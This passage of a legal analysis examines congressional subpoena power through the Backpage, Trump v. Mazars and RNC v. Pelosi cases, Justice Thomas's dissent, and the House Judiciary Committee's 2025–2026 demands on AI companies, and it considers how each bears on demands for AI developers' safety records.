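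Backpage had told the subcommittee that the only way to reconstruct its current moderation practices was to read hundreds of employees' e-mails, because it did not record those practices in written policies. "So be it," Collyer wrote. Her answer would matter to any AI developer whose staff settle safety questions in chat messages without writing formal assessments, because a committee has a better reason to demand informal records when a company puts less into final documents.

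### The ruling disappears

Ferrer appealed and asked the courts to put the order on hold, but the Supreme Court refused on 13 September 2016. He produced about 110,000 pages the same day. He also asked Collyer for permission to withhold some documents under attorney-client privilege. He had mentioned the privilege to the subcommittee in 2015 but had not listed any documents. Inside Political Law's *Latest Twist in Backpage Litigation* (2016) reported that Collyer ruled he could no longer assert it. The D.C. Circuit let him withhold those documents while it considered his appeal.

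The appeals court never decided whether Collyer was right. The subcommittee held its last hearing in January 2017, published its report, closed the investigation and asked the court to dismiss the appeal. Judge David Tatel (2017), in *Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations v. Ferrer*, agreed that the case was moot. The subcommittee no longer wanted the documents Ferrer had withheld, and the court could not make it return the ones he had produced. The court also vacated Collyer's orders, and the subcommittee did not oppose that step.

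Inside Political Law's *D.C. Circuit Dismisses Major Case Concerning Attorney-Client Privilege in Congressional Investigations* (2017) says the vacatur "effectively wipes the slate clean". That is correct as a matter of precedent, though one trial judge's opinion would not have bound other judges anyway. Lawyers can still cite Collyer's reasoning, and a new judge may find it persuasive. Her conclusions on purpose and motive should hold up best because they closely follow Supreme Court decisions that still stand, while her privilege ruling is much less secure.

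Tatel also wrote that the subcommittee had obtained the documents "in service of legitimate legislative purposes". A committee could cite this appeals court statement in its favor, but the court was deciding whether the case was moot and did not examine whether the purposes were legitimate.

The harsher lesson of Tatel's opinion for companies is that obeying an order can end their appeal. Ferrer lost his appeal on the 110,000 pages because he obeyed the order. Tatel explained that to get a ruling, Ferrer would have had to defy it and let the judge hold him in contempt. A witness named Cammisano had done this in an earlier Senate case. A judge ordered him jailed, and the D.C. Circuit considered his objections in 1981 and rejected them.

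### From edited advertisements to FOSTA

The subcommittee had found some evidence without Ferrer's help. An outside contractor that screened advertisements for Backpage had e-mails in which managers told its workers to delete suspicious phrases and publish the rest. In one, Ferrer told them to remove references to 15- and 30-minute sessions, which are standard in the illegal sex trade. But the senators did not know how much of this editing took place or what rules it followed.

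The records that Ferrer produced under the court's order helped fill that gap. The staff report, printed with the hearing record as the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Backpage.com's Knowing Facilitation of Online Sex Trafficking* (2017), described a software filter that deleted words such as "teenage" and "amber alert" from advertisements before they appeared. This made the crime harder to see without helping the child in the advertisement. The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), which collects reports of child trafficking, wrote in its *Backpage Update* that it was especially disturbed to learn that Backpage had also deliberately underreported suspected cases to it. The company closed its adult section to American users the night before the January hearing, citing "unconstitutional government censorship".

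Later that year, Portman and other senators introduced a bill to change Section 230. At a November hearing on the House version, recorded in the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *The Latest Developments in Combating Online Sex Trafficking* (2017), a member praised the subcommittee's work and called its report "truly frightening". President Trump signed the final law, the Allow States and Victims to Fight Online Sex Trafficking Act (FOSTA), in April 2018. FOSTA lets victims and state prosecutors pursue websites in some trafficking cases that Section 230 used to block, and makes it a federal crime to run a website with the intent to promote or facilitate prostitution.

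*The Federal Government Wages an Investigation Into Backpage.com*, by the advocacy group Decriminalize Sex Work, notes that people have cited the subcommittee's findings as the main reason Congress passed FOSTA. The findings were probably not the only reason, since judges and victims' lawyers had been pointing to the same gap in Section 230 for years. Federal agents seized Backpage under existing laws a few days before Trump signed FOSTA, and Ferrer pleaded guilty to federal charges that month, so Congress may not have needed the new law.

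Still, a committee could hardly show a more direct path from subpoena to statute. It also supports the courts' refusal to look into motive, because the senator who had promised to go after Backpage really was working toward legislation.

### Moderation records and AI safety records

A committee that wanted an AI developer's test results could make much of the same argument as the subcommittee. Test results, like moderation records, concern a company's private methods for preventing harm to the public, and outsiders know mainly what the company chooses to tell them. Backpage advertised its moderation, as AI developers advertise their safety testing, and Collyer thought a company could not do so and then refuse to document how it moderated.

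The legislative connection is similar too. The subcommittee was checking whether a law that relied on websites to police themselves had worked. A committee could ask the same about California's SB 53, which relies on developers' own safety frameworks. If Congress passed the draft House bill to suspend such state laws, the committee could also make the subcommittee's argument that Congress must oversee a field it has barred states from regulating.

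The suspicion of crime influenced Collyer's whole opinion, especially her treatment of the First Amendment. Most AI safety testing raises no such suspicion, so a developer with a good reputation might get a more patient hearing. But its speech claim would often be weaker, because testing whether a model can help build a weapon is not much like an editor choosing what to print. Instructions about how a chatbot should discuss an election would be closer to Backpage's editorial policies, and *Moody* might help the developer there.

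The subcommittee also had one narrow subject, and by the time it reached court it had cut its demands from 41 categories to three, so Collyer never had to decide whether the July subpoena was valid. AI safety covers cyberattacks, biological weapons, deception by models, theft of their weights and much else, handled by different teams with different records. A committee that asked for all of it at once would be defending a subpoena more like the July one, and would face the trade-off between *McPhaul* and *Watkins*.

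AI safety documents are also less settled than a list of banned words, which is easy to request and understand. Developers revise their tests from one model to the next and abandon some halfway, so a committee may receive several contradictory drafts and no final version.

Automated tests can also generate far more text than any group of moderators could write, some of it dangerous to circulate. That gives a developer a better burden objection than Ferrer had, provided it quantifies the burden, which he avoided doing. It could tell the committee how many transcripts the request covers and how long a safe review would take, then offer the summary reports and a sample. If the committee rejected the offer and sued, a judge would have those figures to consider.

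## Trump v. Mazars: using one company as a case study, and the argument against subpoenas for private papers

Backpage lost on legislative purpose under rules that the Supreme Court had settled by the 1970s. In *Trump v. Mazars* (2020), the Court tightened those rules for subpoenas seeking a president's personal papers. An AI developer would be interested in the Court's remark about using the president as a "case study" and in a dissent that would put a company's files out of reach of most committees.

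### Four subpoenas in five days

In April 2019 three House committees issued four subpoenas for the financial records of President Trump, his family and his businesses, none of them addressed to the president. The Financial Services and Intelligence committees sent identical subpoenas to Deutsche Bank. Financial Services also subpoenaed Capital One, another bank, and the Oversight Committee subpoenaed Mazars USA, the president's accounting firm, for records from 2011 through 2018.

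The committees wanted much of the same material for different reasons, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's opinion in *Trump v. Mazars USA, LLP* (2020). Financial Services was studying how criminals launder money through shell companies and expensive real estate. The Intelligence Committee was investigating foreign efforts to influence American politics, and its chairman promised legislation to counter them. Elijah Cummings, who chaired Oversight, wanted to know whether the president had broken the law, had undisclosed conflicts of interest, had taken payments from governments in violation of the Constitution, or had misreported his finances. He wrote that these questions informed the committee's review of "multiple laws and legislative proposals", but he didn't name any.

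Trump sued the accountants and the banks to stop them from complying. The companies took no position on the law, and the committees voluntarily joined the lawsuits to defend their subpoenas, so the immunity that had ended the Servicemen's Fund's suit did not block Trump's. Two appeals courts ruled for the committees. On 9 July 2020 the Supreme Court voted seven to two to send both cases back to those courts.

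Chief Justice John Roberts repeated the general limits from *McGrain* and *Watkins* without adding to them, then rejected both sides' tests. Trump wanted the House to prove that the records were "demonstrably critical" to a legislative purpose, a standard from the litigation over President Nixon's White House tapes. Roberts limited that standard to confidential conversations between a president and his advisers. A company that asks a judge to apply it to test results therefore wants more protection than a sitting president received for his bank records.

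The House had argued that the ordinary test was enough, under which the records only had to concern a subject on which Congress could legislate. But at oral argument its lawyer could not identify any kind of information that would fail this test. Roberts pointed out that a president's medical records could relate to health reform and his school transcripts to education reform. Subpoenas to AI developers raise the same worry. Roberts thought a limitless power was unacceptable between rival branches, but he did not say whether it was acceptable when a committee used it against anyone else.

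### What a president gets and a company does not

In place of the two tests, Roberts gave judges four considerations for a subpoena seeking a president's personal papers. The ordinary rules have a weaker counterpart for most of them:

| What a judge asks about a president's papers | What a judge asks about a company's papers |
|---|---|
| Could Congress reasonably get the information elsewhere? | Usually nothing, unless the request burdens political association |
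| Is the subpoena no broader than reasonably necessary? | Are the papers relevant to the inquiry, which may itself be broad? |
| Has Congress given detailed evidence of its legislative purpose? | Could Congress legislate on the subject? If so, the judge presumes the purpose |
| How heavy is the burden, given that a rival branch is imposing it? | Has the company shown that the burden is unreasonable? |

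Roberts based all four on the separation of powers. Congress and the president deal with each other continually, and a committee could use subpoenas to harass a president or make him compliant. The president is also the only person who makes up a whole branch of government, so his private affairs are hard to separate from his office. For two centuries the two branches had settled such disputes by bargaining, and Roberts feared that Congress would stop bargaining if it could always win in court. The *Harvard Law Review* comment *Trump v. Mazars USA, LLP* (2020) found only a weak connection between this history of negotiation and the test the Court announced.

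None of these reasons applies to an AI developer. Anthropic and OpenAI have no constitutional powers for a committee to usurp, and a committee that burdens their executives isn't weakening another branch of government. Roberts emphasized this difference near the end of his opinion by quoting *Watkins* on the duty of "all citizens" to cooperate when Congress needs information for lawmaking, and italicizing "citizens".

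A company's best argument from *Mazars* concerns the evidence of Congress's legislative purpose. Roberts took his preference for detailed evidence from *Watkins*, whose defendant was a union organizer, so it can't apply only to presidents. He also wrote that detail matters particularly when Congress is considering laws that raise "sensitive constitutional issues", such as laws about the presidency. A law about what a chatbot may say on political subjects would raise such issues too. If a committee wanted the instructions a developer gives its chatbot on those subjects, the developer could plausibly ask a judge to require a fuller explanation than *McGrain* does. Its case for a fuller explanation would be much weaker if the committee were considering a law on testing models for dangerous capabilities.

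### One developer as a case study

In the case-study remark, Roberts was answering a footnote in the Second Circuit's decision on the dispute over the banks. The court had said it was "appropriate" for the House to use Trump's dealings with Deutsche Bank as a case study in whether the country needed new banking laws. Roberts disagreed, writing that because of the president's "unique constitutional position", Congress may not use him that way for general legislation.

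*Mazars* did not decide whether Congress may use a private company as a case study. But Roberts's reason for limiting the use of a president as one applies only to presidents, and he distinguished the case from *Barenblatt* and *Eastland* without questioning either. Congress has also long used single companies as case studies. The Senate committee in *Sinclair* looked at how one oil company had obtained one lease, and the subcommittee that investigated Backpage used that website to study how Section 230 was working. A rule against case studies would prevent Congress from investigating most industrial accidents, which usually involve only one company.

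A committee could therefore probably examine a single AI developer to write a law for all of them. It would not have to show that the developer was typical, or that the committee had asked the developer's competitors first. An unusual company may even be more useful to study, for instance if it has had a serious incident or tests its models in a way that Congress is considering making mandatory.

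The developer could still object that the records requested aren't pertinent to the inquiry. Judge Debra Livingston, dissenting in the Second Circuit, saw no clear reason why an inquiry into gaps in banking regulation needed over a decade of records about one family. Her reasoning makes sense for private companies too. Suppose a committee says it is studying how the industry tests models before release, but asks one developer for its founders' personal investments. The case-study argument would support a close look at that developer's testing, but not the request about investments, unless the committee had reason to think the investments affected release decisions.

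When the Mazars case returned to the D.C. Circuit, Chief Judge Sri Srinivasan (2022), in *Trump v. Mazars USA, LLP*, let the committee use Trump's records partly because the proposed laws were specific to presidents. With a private developer, a general law is the safer justification, because the Constitution prohibits bills of attainder, which are laws that punish a particular person without a trial. Courts have generally assumed that this prohibition protects companies as well. If a committee wanted records only to write a law penalizing one named developer, the developer could argue, as in *Kilbourn*, that no valid law could result.

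That argument has limits, because a law can name a company without punishing it. In 2018 the D.C. Circuit upheld a law barring federal agencies from using products made by the Russian cybersecurity company Kaspersky Lab, reasoning that Congress was protecting government networks. A committee deciding whether agencies should stop buying one developer's models could rely on that decision.

Being the only developer under investigation can be a disadvantage, since a hearing may frighten customers while competitors with similar problems avoid attention. But judges do not examine a committee's motive for choosing its target, so the developer would have to complain to the committee. It could offer to cooperate if the committee sent the same questions to its competitors, which might also improve the resulting law.

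### Fifty-eight pages of reasons

After the Supreme Court's ruling, two of the three committees narrowed their demands. Financial Services withdrew its subpoena to Capital One and said it would stop asking Deutsche Bank for the president's own information. The Intelligence Committee shortened its date range and focused on financial ties to foreigners.

The Oversight Committee kept its request the same but explained it better. Cummings's original memorandum was three and a half pages long. In August 2020 his successor, Carolyn Maloney, wrote a 58-page one describing bills on presidents' financial disclosures, their contracts with the government, and payments to their businesses by foreign and American officials. It explained what the accounting records would add to each bill. The committee attached this memorandum when it reissued the subpoena in February 2021.

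Trump objected that the committee had invented these reasons to defend the subpoena in court. Backpage's lawyers had made a similar complaint, also relying on *Rumely*, but Judge Collyer had not needed to resolve it. Srinivasan resolved it, at least for a civil suit. He explained that the witnesses in *Rumely* and *Watkins* faced punishment for refusing to answer, so they were entitled to know when they refused whether the law required them to answer. Nobody was prosecuting Trump or Mazars, and Trump had had plenty of time to respond to the memorandum, so the court could consider it.

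If a developer sues over a subpoena, or a chamber of Congress sues the developer for refusing to comply, the developer therefore can't count on holding the committee to a vague first letter. The letter would matter much more in a prosecution for contempt.

Srinivasan said a committee must show more than potential relevance to get a president's papers, but need not show a "demonstrated, specific need". The committee met that standard for only part of its request. In a passage quoted by Law & Crime, the court allowed it documents from November 2016 through 2018 about Trump's lease of his Washington hotel from the government, and documents from 2017 and 2018 about his financial ties to foreign and American governments. The San Mateo Daily Journal reported that a trial judge had already narrowed the request before the appeals court narrowed it further.

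The court also accepted that the committee could seek the records because they might persuade other legislators that a problem was serious enough to require a law. An AI committee could make the same argument for a developer's incident reports, because legislators who doubt that models behave dangerously may find a company's own account more convincing than an outsider's warning.

The original subpoena had expired with the old Congress in January 2021, but the case survived. A House rule lets a committee continue its predecessor's litigation, and Srinivasan added that courts could hear the dispute anyway because it was likely to recur and couldn't be fully litigated within one Congress. A developer therefore can't assume that a lawsuit will end when the Congress does. A change of majority is more likely to end it. Trump and the committee settled in September 2022, nearly three and a half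 years after the first subpoena, and the committee began to receive records, but a new Republican chairman stopped the process in 2023.

### When someone else holds the records

Accountants and banks held Trump's records, but Roberts held that this made no difference. Otherwise, he wrote, Congress could declare "open season" on whatever a president had entrusted to schools, archives or internet companies. His concern was again to protect the presidency. The question of records held by another company arose for a private organization in 2022, when the Republican National Committee (RNC) tried to stop a subpoena to its e-mail vendor.

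The House committee investigating the 6 January 2021 attack on the Capitol wanted to know how the Republican Party had spread claims that Democrats had stolen the presidential election. On 23 February 2022 it subpoenaed Salesforce, whose software the Republican National Committee (RNC) had used to send fundraising e-mails. The committee asked for the number of people who had opened each e-mail, logs of the staff who had worked on them, and Salesforce's own reports on how the party and the Trump campaign had used its platform. Salesforce told the RNC about the subpoena the next day. The RNC sued the committee, its members and Speaker Nancy Pelosi, and later added Salesforce as a defendant.

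In *Republican National Committee v. Pelosi*, Judge Timothy Kelly (2022) dismissed the claims against the House defendants because they were immune under *Eastland*, but he allowed the suit against Salesforce to continue. The RNC would suffer the injury it feared only if Salesforce handed over the data, and an order to Salesforce could prevent that. Kelly left two difficult questions undecided, assuming in the RNC's favor that the case could proceed without the committee and that a private vendor that obeys a subpoena counts as an arm of the government. The second assumption mattered because most of the RNC's constitutional claims applied only to government action.

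The RNC then lost on the merits. One of its complaints was that the committee had not recommended any draft legislation that the records would help with. Kelly mentioned Roberts's four considerations only for comparison and noted that they concerned a president's personal information. He agreed that more detail about legislative purpose is better "in any context", but he did not require it. To judge relevance, he used a phrase from *McPhaul* and asked whether the records were "not plainly incompetent or irrelevant to any lawful purpose" of the committee.

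The records easily met this standard. They included figures on holiday greetings and on e-mails about other elections, which plainly had not caused the attack, but Kelly accepted the committee's explanation that it needed them for comparison, to see whether messages about a stolen election had attracted unusual interest. A committee investigating AI could use the same reasoning to request records of uneventful tests alongside those in which a model misbehaved, because it would need both to tell how often the misbehavior happened.

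The RNC also cited tweets and interviews in which committee members talked about exposing those responsible and bringing them to justice. Kelly thought it might be reasonable to conclude that the committee had a law-enforcement purpose as well. But an improper purpose invalidates a subpoena only if it is the sole purpose, and the committee had a legislative one.

Kelly took the First Amendment claim more seriously. Democrats dominated the committee and competed with Republicans in elections, so he treated giving the committee the RNC's internal figures as similar to publishing them. He required the request to be narrowly tailored to an important interest. The request met that standard largely because the committee had negotiated its meaning with Salesforce and confirmed that it did not want donors' names or other personal information. Kelly wrote that he would have faced "a much different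 question" with the original request. An AI developer could make a comparable claim about its plans for fighting a bill or supporting a candidate.

These negotiations also show why a customer cannot be sure that a record holder will defend it. Salesforce called itself essentially a third party to the dispute. It gave the RNC some protection by objecting that the subpoena might require it to disclose the contents of communications covered by the Stored Communications Act. That federal law restricts what service providers may reveal about material they store for customers. The committee said it was not seeking such content, so Kelly did not have to decide whether the act would have blocked a demand for it. An AI developer whose files are on a cloud provider's computers may find this objection more useful than anything in *Mazars*, though it would not protect the provider's own reports or billing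 records.

Kelly delayed the effect of his decision for a few days because no court could make the committee return the data once it had them. On 25 May 2022, three D.C. Circuit judges in *Republican National Committee v. Pelosi* ordered Salesforce not to release the records during the appeal. They told the lawyers to address the questions Kelly had avoided. They also asked whether the committee as a body was immune, as its members were, and whether Salesforce might share that immunity.

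The committee had warned that even a modest delay would deprive it of key information, but four days after the injunction it asked for a slower schedule. On 2 September it withdrew the subpoena and promised not to renew it, so the RNC kept its data from the committee despite losing in the trial court. The D.C. Circuit then dismissed the appeal as moot and vacated Kelly's judgment, citing the "important and unsettled constitutional questions" the case would have presented.

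A developer in the RNC's position would therefore have some reason to sue, but it would need to learn of the subpoena in time. *Mazars* does not require a cloud provider to warn its customers. A developer can require notice in its contracts with cloud providers, and it should probably do the same with outside evaluators who hold its records. It would also have to persuade a judge to block the transfer while the case was pending, which the RNC managed only on appeal.

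### Thomas and the papers of private citizens

Only Justice Clarence Thomas's dissent in *Mazars* would protect a developer's files in general. He would have held that Congress cannot use its legislative powers to subpoena "private, nonofficial documents" from anyone. Justice Samuel Alito, the other dissenter, called this a valuable argument but assumed for the sake of argument that it was wrong. He would have required the House to explain more fully why it needed the president's records.

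Thomas reasoned that Congress has only the investigative powers that its listed powers necessarily imply. *Justice Thomas's Dissent in Trump v. Mazars* (2020), a post on the congressional law blog Point of Order, describes this premise as fairly uncontroversial, apart from the old dispute over what "necessary" means. The disagreement is about the history Thomas used to apply it.

Justice Thomas rejected Parliament as a model because Parliament was supreme and Congress is not. He also thought the colonial and early state investigations did not support a power to subpoena private papers for legislation. Some were about government business, others were not connected to legislation, and others punished people for insulting or bribing legislators. Maryland's constitution of 1776 let its legislature call for "public or official papers", which suggested to him that private papers were different.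 The House committee on General St. Clair's defeat in 1792 had authority to demand papers, but it never subpoenaed private ones.

Thomas's best evidence is the House's 1827 debate on whether its Committee on Manufactures could send for persons and papers for the tariff bill. Supporters said that Congress needed the information to legislate, while opponents called the power "novel" and "extraordinary". According to Thomas, the House let the committee summon people but not papers, but the older edition of the Constitution Annotated describes the vote as granting power over both. *Justice Thomas, the Committee on Manufactures, and the Precedent of 1827* (Point of Order, 2020) explains that Thomas relied on the opponents' arguments as well as on the vote.

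Thomas acknowledged that Congress had begun to subpoena private papers by the end of the 1830s, but he stressed that the practice was controversial. John Quincy Adams, then a House member, compared an 1832 investigation of the Bank of the United States to a search under a general warrant. Senator Charles Sumner called the power a "dangerous absurdity" during the investigation of John Brown's raid. Thomas also cited private letters in which Justice Miller, the author of *Kilbourn*, wrote that most of the Court doubted whether Congress could punish any witness who defied an investigation. Miller had left this out of the opinion to avoid deciding more than necessary.

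Thomas's criticism of *McGrain* is persuasive. That case concerned testimony, Van Devanter identified no early subpoena for private papers, and the Court later extended his reasoning to papers without re-examining the history. But Thomas's evidence on what the early House thought it could do helps him less. Even on his account, the House agreed in 1827 to make private citizens give evidence so that it could write a tariff law, which supports an implied power to compel information from businesses. Thomas expressed no opinion on testimony, and he distinguished papers partly because the Fourth Amendment protects them from unreasonable searches. However, that amendment limits how the government may obtain papers, and courts and agencies routinely subpoena them.

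The absence of earlier subpoenas is also ambiguous. Congress regulated few private businesses in its first decades, so it had little reason to ask for their records. Adams and Sumner were arguing against what their colleagues were doing, and the Senate had jailed the witness whose case Sumner took up. The Constitutional Accountability Center, an advocacy group that filed a brief for the Oversight Committee, notes that the D.C. Circuit's first decision in the case traced legislative investigations back to the late seventeenth century. Thomas would answer that those investigations did not demand private papers for lawmaking. But by 2020 Congress had been demanding private papers for about 180 years, and the Court often gives weight to a practice that old.

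Thomas would have had courts reject every legislative subpoena for private papers. Josh Chafetz, a Georgetown law professor who studies the history of congressional power, made nearly the opposite criticism of *Mazars*, that even the majority's compromise gave judges too much say over what Congress may find out. His 2021 *Georgetown Law Journal* article, "Nixon/Trump: Strategies of Judicial Aggrandizement", argued that the justices had used the dispute to increase their own power, largely at Congress's expense.

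Judge Neomi Rao, who dissented when the D.C. Circuit first heard the case and later sat on the RNC panel, thought the House had to use impeachment to investigate illegal conduct by a president. That rule wouldn't help a company, which can't be impeached. Point of Order's *Justice Thomas and Judge Rao* (2020) notes that Thomas acknowledged that Congress had investigated presidents' wrongdoing without impeachment proceedings. He objected to the kind of document being subpoenaed, so his argument extends to private businesses.

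If the Court adopted Thomas's rule, a committee drafting an AI law could no longer compel a developer to produce its test results, incident logs or internal memos. Presumably it couldn't compel a cloud provider to produce them either. It might still be able to question the engineers under oath, because Thomas left open whether Congress can compel testimony. But the engineers couldn't reproduce thousands of test transcripts from memory, and the committee would have no documents to check their answers against. Letters requesting voluntary disclosure would become more important, but companies could ignore them with less risk.

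Congress could get around Thomas's rule by passing a law that requires developers to give their safety records to a federal agency, as it did with tobacco companies in 2009, and then overseeing the agency. But Thomas did not say whether a company's report becomes an official document once the government has it. Congress would also have to write the law before seeing evidence that might show what it should require, which is the difficulty *McGrain* was meant to solve. An impeachment inquiry into an official who had dealt with a developer might also reach the developer's papers, but it would be poorly suited to studying model testing.

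No other justice joined Thomas's opinion, and adopting it would mean abandoning *Eastland* and *McPhaul*, both of which upheld subpoenas for private records. In November 2022 the Court refused to block the January 6 committee's subpoena to T-Mobile for the phone records of Kelli Ward, who chaired the Arizona Republican Party. Thomas and Alito would have blocked it. A developer that wants to preserve Thomas's argument for a future Supreme Court can include it in its written objections with little effort, but a lower court would have to reject it.

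## The House Judiciary Committee's demands on AI companies, 2025 and 2026

Justice Thomas's view remains a dissent, so committees can still subpoena companies' files as well as request them. Jim Jordan, the Ohio Republican who chairs the House Judiciary Committee, has done both with AI developers. His subject was free speech, but one of his requests was broad enough to include safety records. No company appears to have challenged any of these demands in court.

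| Date | Recipients | Form | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 February 2025 | Eight technology companies | Subpoenas | Foreign governments' rules on online speech |
| 13 March 2025 | Sixteen companies that work on AI | Letters | Biden administration pressure to limit AI output |
| 5 November 2025 | OpenAI | Subpoena | Foreign governments' rules on online speech |
| 16 March 2026 | Ten companies, including OpenAI | Letters about existing subpoenas | Messages from European regulators |

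Jordan had been asking about AI for at least a year before this. NewsBusters' *Jordan Tells Google Parent Co. to Provide Info* (2024) reported that he wrote to a lawyer for Alphabet, Google's parent company, in March 2024. He asked for documents on government pressure to censor AI, and for interviews with a senior product director for Gemini, Google's AI model, and the head of Google's Responsible Innovation team.

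### Letters that the press called subpoenas

The House Judiciary Committee's records show that the sixteen companies received letters in March 2025, although Engadget's *House GOP subpoenas tech companies over AI 'censorship pressure' from Biden administration* and AppleInsider reported that they all received subpoenas. The committee's online index, *Letters*, labels the sixteen items of 13 March "letter to" or just "to", but labels the eight February items, and another that Jordan sent Alphabet on 6 March, "Subpoena to". The Benton Institute's *Chairman Jordan Seeks Documents About Biden-Harris Censorship Pressure on Artificial Intelligence Companies*, which summarizes the committee's announcement, also calls the 13 March items letters.

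The index is incomplete, since it omits the November subpoena to OpenAI, but it lists the sixteen under a different label from the subpoenas of two weeks earlier. Press details are also consistent with a letter. According to AppleInsider, the committee asked Apple to send documents by 27 March and to preserve related records. The House chairmen later made the same kind of request to DoorDash in a letter that was not legally binding.

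OpenAI and Anthropic could therefore have declined to answer without risking contempt. But if either company had included a lawyer's memo in its reply, it would have had no subpoena to cite if an opponent later claimed it had waived privilege.

However, a letter from a House chair can quickly turn into a subpoena. The index shows that Jordan and two colleagues wrote to eight health insurers on 15 December 2025 and to all eight again, "on Subpoena", on 9 February 2026. It shows no similar step against the sixteen companies over the Biden administration and AI.

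### Safety records in a free-speech inquiry

Jordan asked the sixteen companies for documents from 1 January 2020 to 20 January 2025, the day President Biden left office. The request, as quoted by Engadget, covered the "moderation, deletion, suppression, restriction, or reduced circulation" of an AI model's content, inputs or outputs. It included the companies' communications about this with the executive branch, with foreign governments working with the executive branch, and with third parties, and their internal discussions of those communications. According to the Benton Institute's summary, the stated purpose was to inform "legislative reforms to protect Americans' civil liberties" as AI developed.

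Jordan based his suspicion of pressure largely on the Biden administration's safety policy. According to AppleInsider, in his letter to Apple he cited AI companies' voluntary commitments to the White House in 2023 and 2024, which included reducing "harmful bias". He also cited Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, and agreements under which some developers gave the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, access to major new models before and after release. OpenAI and Anthropic signed those agreements in August 2024.

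Jordan was worried about political bias, but his wording was broad enough to include safety restrictions on a model's output, such as a refusal to explain how to grow a dangerous virus. If a developer discussed such refusals with NIST, the request covered the messages and the staff's internal notes about them. It probably also covered correspondence with an outside testing firm about which answers to block, because the firm was a third party. The request probably did not cover a test that the developer ran alone and discussed with nobody outside the company, even if the results were alarming.

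It is unclear whether any safety records reached the committee this way. According to PPC Land, Alphabet told Jordan in September 2025 that it had produced "more than 40 sets of responsive documents" and that 20 of its executives had voluntarily given interviews. But Alphabet was counting its responses to all of the committee's investigations. The committee's announcements about what it has received concern foreign regulation of online platforms and do not report what the sixteen companies sent about AI.

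### OpenAI and the foreign regulators

The February 2025 subpoenas went to Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta, Microsoft, Rumble, TikTok and X. In the cover letter to X, the House Judiciary Committee (2025) demanded the company's communications with foreign governments about complying with "foreign censorship laws, regulations, judicial orders, or other government-initiated efforts", and its internal discussion of what those governments had said. The letter gives no starting date.

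Jordan stated a legislative purpose there more carefully than many chairs do. He cited the House rule that gives his committee jurisdiction over "civil liberties", said the committee needed the facts to write laws protecting American speech from foreign censorship, and named a bill from the previous Congress, the No Censors on our Shores Act. He argued that social media companies usually apply one set of rules worldwide, so a European law could change what Americans can read.

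Jordan extended the theory to chatbots in November. MLex's *US House Judiciary Chair Jordan subpoenas OpenAI's communications to foreign governments* (2025) describes a demand for OpenAI's communications with foreign governments about content moderation. MLex connected the demand to the European Union's Digital Services Act, which puts extra duties on "very large online platforms", and said that ChatGPT was one of them. Bloomberg Law's *Key House Republican Presses OpenAI's CEO Over Foreign Rules* (2025) reports that Jordan was also concerned about British and Brazilian rules on disinformation and harmful content. Neither account gives the dates the subpoena covered.

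In March 2026 Jordan wrote to ten companies already under subpoena. They now included OpenAI, Reddit and Elon Musk's AI company xAI, which had merged with X a year earlier. Politico had reported that European officials were switching from e-mail to an encrypted app, with messages set to delete automatically. In response, the House Judiciary Committee (2026) told TikTok that the subpoena was "continuing in nature", so the company had to save and hand over new messages as they arrived, including those set to disappear. The same kind of instruction in a safety inquiry would require a developer to keep sending test results as its staff produced them. OpenAI's duty to comply will end with this Congress on 3 January 2027 unless the next committee issues a new subpoena.

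By then the companies had produced "thousands of internal documents and communications", according to the House Judiciary Committee's *Chairman Jordan Probes EU Bureaucrats Hiding Efforts to Censor American Speech* (2026). Staff had used them in two reports, in July 2025 and February 2026. The February report, summarized in the committee's *New Report Exposes European Commission Decade-Long Campaign to Censor American Speech* (2026), describes more than 100 private meetings since 2020 in which, it alleges, the European Commission pressed platforms to change their global rules. *House Judiciary Committee Reveals EU Censorship of Americans*, by the advocacy group Foundation for Freedom Online, names TikTok, Meta, Google and X as sources of the documents. The committee has not said how many came from OpenAI, and the February report's findings are about social media.

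### Would the free-speech purpose have held up?

If Jordan had turned his March 2025 letters into subpoenas and Anthropic had refused to comply, the company would have had little chance of defeating the whole inquiry. Congress can plainly pass a law about what federal employees may ask of AI companies. In June 2026 Representative Harriet Hageman, a Wyoming Republican, introduced such a bill, the Preventing AI Censorship Act. It would let Americans sue federal employees who coerce or encourage an AI company to alter a model's outputs or training data because of a viewpoint, according to her office's *Rep. Hageman Introduces Bill to Hold Federal Employees Accountable for AI Censorship* (2026). Hageman cited a December 2024 House report on the Biden administration and AI as background. Jordan did not need a pending bill in 2025, but this one makes it hard to call his inquiry fruitless in the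 sense Justice Miller used in *Kilbourn*.

Anthropic also would have gained little from arguing that *McGrain*'s presumption is weaker for private businesses. The companies held the records, but the inquiry was about the conduct of federal officials, as it was in *McGrain*.

The foreign inquiry concerns European law, which Congress cannot repeal, but Congress can regulate foreign commerce and decide which foreigners may enter the United States. The No Censors on our Shores Act would have used the power over entry to keep out foreign officials who censored Americans. Legislators deciding whether to punish regulators in Brussels have an obvious use for records of what those regulators demanded.

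The sixteen companies would have had better arguments on pertinence. The request covered records from as early as January 2020, when Donald Trump was president, and records from that year could not show that the Biden administration had pressured anyone. Jordan could have replied that he needed them for comparison, the explanation Judge Kelly accepted in the Republican National Committee's case. A developer could also have objected that a filter against bomb-making instructions has nothing to do with viewpoints. But a law like Hageman's has to distinguish political pressure from a reasonable request to keep a model from helping terrorists, and its drafters would want to see examples of both. That is a good enough reason to ask for some of the records, but a much less convincing one to ask for every message about every filter over five years.

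The free-speech purpose depends on a government having tried to influence the company, and this limit matters more for future safety inquiries. To demand a developer's private tests of whether a model could break into computer networks, a chair would have to cite another subject of legislation, such as security standards or liability for harm, and confirm that the House had given the committee authority over it.

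### The charge of political pressure

Jordan's critics accuse him of pressuring companies over content moderation, the same conduct he says he is investigating. In September 2025 Alphabet wrote to him that Biden officials had "pressed the Company" about COVID-19 videos that broke none of its rules, and that government attempts to dictate moderation were "unacceptable and wrong". It also said YouTube would let some banned creators return. Techdirt's *Jim Jordan Celebrates Google Caving To His Pressure* (2025), by the technology writer Mike Masnick, argued that Jordan's own subpoenas were an attempt to dictate moderation, and that Alphabet was giving in to political pressure in the same letter in which it objected to it. Engadget was skeptical of the AI letters in particular, describing them as an effort to connect "seemingly distant dots".

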